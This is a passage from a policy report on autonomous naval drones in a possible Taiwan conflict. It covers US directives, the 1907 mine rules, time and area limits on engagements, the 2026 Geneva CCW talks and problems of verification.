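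From Guam, the same drone flies for more than 13 hours, and in that time the freighter can travel about 200 nm (375 km). This is at least twice the width of the Taiwan Strait, so no realistic search could confirm in advance that the box will be free of civilian ships. Whoever orders the launch may still be making a judgment about the enemy fleet, but hardly about who else will be there.

A time limit set by this kind of reasoning would give practical effect to the directive's requirement for limits. It would favour fast weapons, short ranges and late updates, and it would let a commander use a weapon that is out of contact without pretending to supervise it. It can't cover events that nobody could have foreseen at launch, such as a crew surrendering or a ship stopping to pick up survivors. Responding to those events requires a working link or a person near enough to see them.

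Having a person nearby does not guarantee a correct decision either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 with snipers, radio intercepts and air support. He approved fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He still opposes letting machines make decisions in close combat on land, where fighters hide among civilians, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work in places with little clutter, including the open ocean. By his description, the Strait is more cluttered than the open ocean because of its ferries and fishing fleets.

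### An update that is overdue

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that deadline passed on 3 September. By early December no new text had appeared in public, and the 2023 version was still the one to rely on. The Pentagon may have finished a draft without publishing it.

Two of the memorandum's goals are in tension when a drone loses its link. The White House wants agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also wants every AI system they adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that is out of contact. Unless the new directive counts limits set before launch as control, drones that hunt for targets without a link will not meet the White House's requirement.

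Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming people in an allied country so that the country's government restricts American access. This danger applies particularly to the Pacific, where American forces depend on bases in Japan and the Philippines. Gallego asked whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons based in their territory or crossing it.

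Congress may settle some of this by law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the directive's review process into its draft of the yearly defence bill. The draft specifies what human judgment requires: operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end an attack, and the weapon must have fail-safes and a record of how it chose its targets. A strict reading of the supervision requirement would rule out most attacks beyond the range of a communications link, though on a looser reading a timer that ends the weapon's search for targets might count as a fail-safe. The committee probably did not mean the strict reading, because in the same draft it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The draft would also give the Pentagon's test office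 more to check, in a year when the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

### A command for autonomous warfare

While the directive waits, the Pentagon is building an organisation to field more of the weapons it governs. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and a team called Project Agincourt to prepare it. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports from an October panel that each armed service will set up its own component.

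A Pentagon memo of 30 November calls for talks with Congress about the Autonomous Warfare Command's powers by 31 December, the nomination of a commander by 7 January 2027 and a first working capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress passes no law in time, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

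Despite the command's name, its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly. The mission does not specify how many of these systems will choose their own targets, and a force of remotely steered drones would fulfill it equally well.

### Permission or brake

One of two common readings of the directive is that it already allows whatever plans for the Pacific need. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, stresses that it only adds a review. Weapons aimed at one ship or one flotilla are exempt from that review, and it can be waived in emergencies.

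The other reading is that the directive slows the Pentagon down. Kahn herself reports that some leaders in the department treated the 2012 version as a barricade. Horowitz, whose office rewrote it, argues in War on the Rocks that myths about the policy have created imaginary barriers and then real ones. The text itself may also cause some of the delay. It requires new approval for a substantial change to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, its targets or the countermeasures it will face, and in Ukraine all of these can change within months. In its 2026 paper, CSIS argues that indefinite caution has its own disadvantage, because Russia learns from every autonomous drone it uses.

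The permissive reading is closer to the text. It is hard to measure how much the review slows anything, since Kahn could find no evidence by 2023 that any weapon had gone through it. The rule does hold back drones that search an area of sea for a type of target, which are also the weapons most likely to hit a ferry. A few months of extra scrutiny for those drones seems reasonable in peacetime. Tan knows of no report that the US has deployed an offensive weapon of this kind, but mentions one project that could produce one, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

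### What China has said

China has not published a comparable directive. Its main public statements are papers for the United Nations talks in Geneva. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It described such weapons by five features that hardly any weapon a navy would want combines. These include being impossible to stop once started, killing regardless of the target and learning in ways their makers did not expect.

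A Chinese paper of 2022 added a class of acceptable autonomous weapons, which people can suspend at any time. A drone hunting under heavy jamming does not belong there either, because no order to suspend would reach it. The weapon that matters most in a Pacific war therefore fits neither of China's two categories. The White House memorandum gives no evidence for its claim that rivals use such technologies with "little regard for appropriate human oversight," but China's public papers are too vague to refute it.

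## Limits on area, time and target type: the 1907 naval mine rules and the Geneva talks of 2026

In 1907, governments agreed on the first rules for a sea weapon that nobody controls, the drifting mine, which explodes against whatever ship touches it. The rules limited how long the mine could stay dangerous but did not require anyone to supervise it. Diplomats in Geneva spent much of 2026 arguing over similar limits for autonomous weapons.

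### One hour for a drifting mine

Hague Convention VIII followed the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, in which both navies laid mines off northern China and many broke loose. China's delegate told the conference in The Hague that drifting mines had since killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians. Under the convention:

- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it.
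- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

The one-hour limit on unanchored mines starts when control ends, so it is the closest thing in treaty law to a rule on lost communications links. It also limits the area at risk. In a 2-knot current, a mine drifts at most 2 nautical miles (nm) in an hour, so it stays within about 13 square nm of sea. After a day, it could be anywhere within about 7,200 square nm. An anchored mine stays where its owner can mark it on a chart, so the convention allows it to stay live, but the owner must try to make it harmless within a limited time and announce the danger zone "as soon as military exigencies permit".

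That last phrase is one of several gaps in the convention. The convention covers only contact mines, so it did not cover the magnetic mines of the Second World War. It bans laying mines off enemy ports with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a navy can avoid the ban by naming a second object. It applies only if every country in the war has joined. Russia had not, so the convention did not formally apply in the First World War.

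Navies mostly followed the rule on torpedoes. They gave up little by doing so, since the enemy can't recover and study a torpedo that sinks after its run. They were worse at following the rule on warning other ships, because a warning reveals where the mines are. In both world wars they laid hundreds of thousands of mines, often without telling neutral countries where. In 1984 the United States mined Nicaraguan harbours without warning, and two years later the International Court of Justice ruled that the failure to warn broke customary law, citing the principles behind the 1907 convention. In 2022 mines from the war in Ukraine drifted to Turkey and Romania, and one damaged a Romanian minesweeper.

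### Missiles beyond the horizon

No treaty sets a similar time limit for missiles. The San Remo Manual of 1994 holds missiles, including those fired beyond the horizon, to the same rules on distinguishing military from civilian targets as other weapons. It requires attackers to do what is feasible to find out what else is in the area and to confine the attack to military objectives. They must also call off the attack once it is clear that it would do excessive harm to civilians.

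An officer can do the first two before launch. Calling off the attack requires a communications link. Without one it isn't feasible, so the officer has to be more careful beforehand. The manual sets no limit on how old a ship's reported position may be or how far a missile may search. It repeats the one-hour limit for drifting mines and adds that they must be directed against a military objective, but it doesn't require a missile that has missed to become harmless.

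That omission mattered less when missiles flew for a few minutes. A slow drone from Guam would fly for more than 13 hours, much longer than the 1907 convention allows an unanchored mine to stay armed.

### Landing ships only, for 40 minutes

The mine rules can be extended to a "bounded engagement", an attack in which people set the area, duration and target types in advance. For example, an officer might send a 100-knot drone against an invasion fleet 80 km away. The drone may attack only if the target is a landing ship, is inside a box of 20 by 20 nautical miles, and is found within 40 minutes of the drone's arrival. If the drone has not attacked by then, it disarms its warhead and crashes into the sea.

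The drone covers 67 nm in those 40 minutes. If its camera can recognise ships in a strip 6 nm wide, it can search the whole box once. Other vessels will also be there. If they are scattered at random and sailing in random directions, the number that are in the box at some point is about

N = ρ (A + v P t / π)

where ρ is the number of vessels per square nm, A is the area of the box, P is its perimeter, v is the vessels' speed and t is the length of the hunt. With ten vessels per 1,000 square nm, all sailing at 15 knots, four are in the box when the drone arrives and between two and three more enter during the hunt.

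The time limit keeps that number low. If the drone could hunt for six hours, about 27 vessels would pass through the box. Suppose the drone checks every vessel and mistakes 5% of them for landing ships. The chance of at least one such mistake is 28% in the 40-minute hunt and 75% in the six-hour one.

The limit on target type protects vessels of other types, provided the software classifies them correctly. Without it, all six or seven vessels would be open to attack. But the limit does not distinguish one side's landing ships from the other's, and Taiwan has them too. It also rules out attacking a requisitioned ferry full of tanks, which a commander may see as a serious flaw.

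The box does less to reduce the number of mistakes, because in 40 minutes the drone would meet about as many vessels anywhere else. But the box lets someone check the traffic beforehand and warn it away, whereas an unconfined drone could attack any of the roughly 140 vessels within 67 nm of where it started its search. A 15-knot freighter can sail 16.5 nm during the flight and the hunt, so a patrol aircraft would have to check the box and a ring that wide around it, a total of about 2,600 square nm, or more than six times the area of the box.

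A longer flight or an older report makes all of this harder, because the box must be big enough to contain the target when the drone arrives. The table assumes a landing ship that can do 20 knots and one drone with the same 6 nm strip.

| Launch and report | Time from report to arrival | Box needed | Time to search it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km away, fresh report | 26 min | 17 by 17 nm | 30 min |
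| 80 km away, report 30 minutes old | 56 min | 37 by 37 nm | 2 h 20 min |
| Guam, fresh report | 13 h 30 min | 540 by 540 nm | 20 days |
| Guam, new position received 80 km from the ship | 26 min | 17 by 17 nm | 30 min |

If a weapon launched from Guam received no update, the box would be too large to be a meaningful limit. A single message late in the flight would shrink it to the size in the example, and short messages are the most likely to get through jamming.

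Jamming can also make a limit on area unreliable, because a drone has to track its position to stay in its box. If its position error without GPS is 2% of the distance flown, it is off by 1.6 km after 80 km and by 50 km after the flight from Guam. After the longer flight, the drone might search an area entirely outside the box the officer drew. A timer needs no outside signal, so a rule for weapons that lose their signals should rely on time more than on area, as the 1907 rule does.

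### Warning ships away

Such limits are in some ways easier to set at sea than on land. Nobody lives in the area where the weapon may operate, and the people there are aboard a small number of large ships that patrol aircraft can count. Mariners already have a worldwide system of radio warnings about dangerous areas, and a ship can leave such an area in an hour or two.

But merchant ships also have a right to be there. Under the San Remo Manual, a navy that declares a zone still has its duties toward ships inside it. The zone may be no larger and last no longer than the war requires, and the navy must announce its location and duration and give neutral ships safe passage where they need it. A warning can fail, as it did when the Harpoon hit the freighter *Jagvivek* in closed waters.

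A warning precise enough to help neutral ships would also help the enemy. If Taiwan announced the 20-mile box and its 40-minute limit, the landing ships would steer around it. A navy would instead have to declare a much larger zone for days and keep the individual boxes secret. That would work far better in an invasion, when most merchant ships want to leave anyway, than in a blockade.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

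Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Taiwan, which is not a UN member, has no seat. The parties set up a group of experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 that group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon may engage and the duration, area and scale of its operations.

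From 2024 to 2026, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, the experts worked on "elements of an instrument", a text that might become a treaty. The chair's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), repeats the limits on target types, duration and area, and adds one on the number of attacks. Under the draft, states should keep weapons within "a defined perimeter" and ensure that people can switch them off in time "and/or" that the weapons destroy or deactivate themselves. The "and/or" means that a drone out of contact could comply with a timer alone. The landing-ship drone in the example would fit the draft quite well. However, the draft contains no figures, and it says only that states "should" take these measures.

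The experts adopted their final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026 but actually the next morning, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, without intervention by a human operator, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

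The important word is "capable". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch said for the record that only what a system can do matters, not the purpose of its design. Under the Pentagon's directive, what a weapon's makers intend matters. A missile that could attack any destroyer would count as autonomous in Geneva even if its makers never meant it to be used that way.

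In den Bosch also explained that the text treats a formation as a "specific group" if the attackers have identified it themselves. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a broader category still counts as autonomous, because the category is not a specific group. The drone told to attack any landing ship in the box is therefore autonomous under the Geneva text, as it is under the Pentagon's.

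The final text is weaker than the drafts. It drops references to design and development, to ethics, and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources. According to that report, American and Russian diplomats made many of the cuts in the last 15 hours, in a closed meeting with about ten legal experts each, and also removed a requirement for human review before an attack on a target that AI had selected. Read strictly, that requirement would have ruled out any weapon that finds and attacks targets without a communications link. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

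It is less clear how much of the wording on area and duration survived. At a preparatory meeting the following week, in den Bosch said that the report specifies how people exercise control and lists measures for it, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama regretted at the same meeting that the report lacked practical guidance on applying human control. France listed four gaps: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, technical details of testing, and how accountability would work in practice. The missing limits on changing parameters matter for the example, because the box doesn't protect anyone if the software is allowed to redraw it. The experts' 2023 agreement, which is also not binding, still recommends limiting target types, area and duration, even if the 2026 report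 lost all these limits.

### What each side wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter rules than any of these drafts contain. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as warships. A bus or ferry that carries soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The landing-ship drone could pass this test, but a drone hunting requisitioned ferries could not. Earlier drafts had included this restriction, but according to the ICRC it was already gone from the July draft, weeks before the final night.

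Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in support, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep human control. The United States praised the report and asked for more time, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about what states already do. Both states oppose a new binding treaty because they consider existing law sufficient, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

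China gave the shortest of these statements. It welcomed the report, said it supported the continuous development of rules for new technologies within the convention, and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. This does not commit China to any position on area, time or target type, and China can leave the objections to Russia and the United States.

### The November conference

The parties met again from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By his account, the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they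 had been removed by half past three.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that the experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and that only then will states decide whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now look outside the convention. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a precedent. Governments negotiated it elsewhere after talks under the same convention had produced only partial limits, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty that left out the American and Chinese navies might still influence their allies and suppliers, but it would not bind the two forces most likely to fight over Taiwan.

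### Limits that outsiders cannot see

Even a binding treaty would be hard to check. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles over three years while inspectors watched. By contrast, a limit on what a drone may attack is a few lines of software, and a drone with a camera and a processor for terminal guidance may already have all the hardware it needs to find and attack targets by itself.

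The difference may be a single software update. A 200-megabyte update takes 16 seconds to load at 100 megabits per second, so a single cable could convert 10,000 stored drones in under two days. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of a drone's software with that of an agreed version, but this would prove only what the drone contained on the day of the inspection. Governments are unlikely to allow even that. Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code.

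Communications denial gives governments a reason to cheat on a ban on onboard target selection, or to refuse to sign one. Suppose that heavy jamming cuts the hit rate of remotely steered drones to 5%, while drones that select their own targets hit 30% of the time. A jammed side that obeys the ban then gets 25 fewer hits for every 100 drones. Obeying it looks dangerous if a rival might load the forbidden software on the first day of the war.

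With the same figures, restraint could mean losing fewer hits. If the drones can lock on to a ship that a person marked before the jamming took effect, and this raises their hit rate under a ban to 20%, the ban results in ten fewer hits. If a rule instead limits the area and duration of the attack, and this lowers the hit rate from 30% to 25%, the result is five fewer hits. A government that expects its communication links to fail is therefore much more likely to accept limits on an attack's area and duration than a ban on the technology.

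Limits on area, time and target type are also somewhat easier to check. Outsiders can't see whether a person or a program chose a ship, but they can often find out where and when it was hit and what kind of ship it was. A ferry sunk 60 miles outside a declared zone is evidence against the attacker, though the attacker may blame a faulty seeker or dispute the position. Each side takes apart the drones it recovers, as Ukraine did with the V2U, and would notice if they had no shutdown timer.

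The convention already has a similar rule for land mines. Its 1996 protocol on mines requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, with at most one in ten failing. They must also have a backup that leaves no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days. The protocol expressly excludes anti-ship mines. A similar standard for drones, measured in minutes rather than days, would suit navies too, because a drone still searching for targets after its attack has ended is a danger to their own ships.

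Navies have also made agreements without inspections. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop their ships from simulating attacks on each other, to signal their manoeuvres and to meet every year to discuss incidents. The agreement worked reasonably well because neither country wanted a collision to start a war. In 2014 the navies of 21 Pacific countries, including China and the United States, adopted a non-binding code under which captains should avoid aiming weapons or fire-control radars at ships they meet. They wrote it with crewed ships in mind. They could add that navies should keep armed drones that have lost contact away from other countries' ships, and agree on a signal to mark such drones.

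The two navies could also agree to warn each other at once when a weapon escapes control. A warning would have come too late to save the captain killed in 2016, two minutes after the accidental launch. Taiwan could still have told China within minutes that the missile in the Strait was a mistake, but China had suspended official contacts with Taiwan's government the week before. In peacetime, such arrangements might keep a drone that has lost its operator from starting a war, but neither navy could count on them once fighting had begun.
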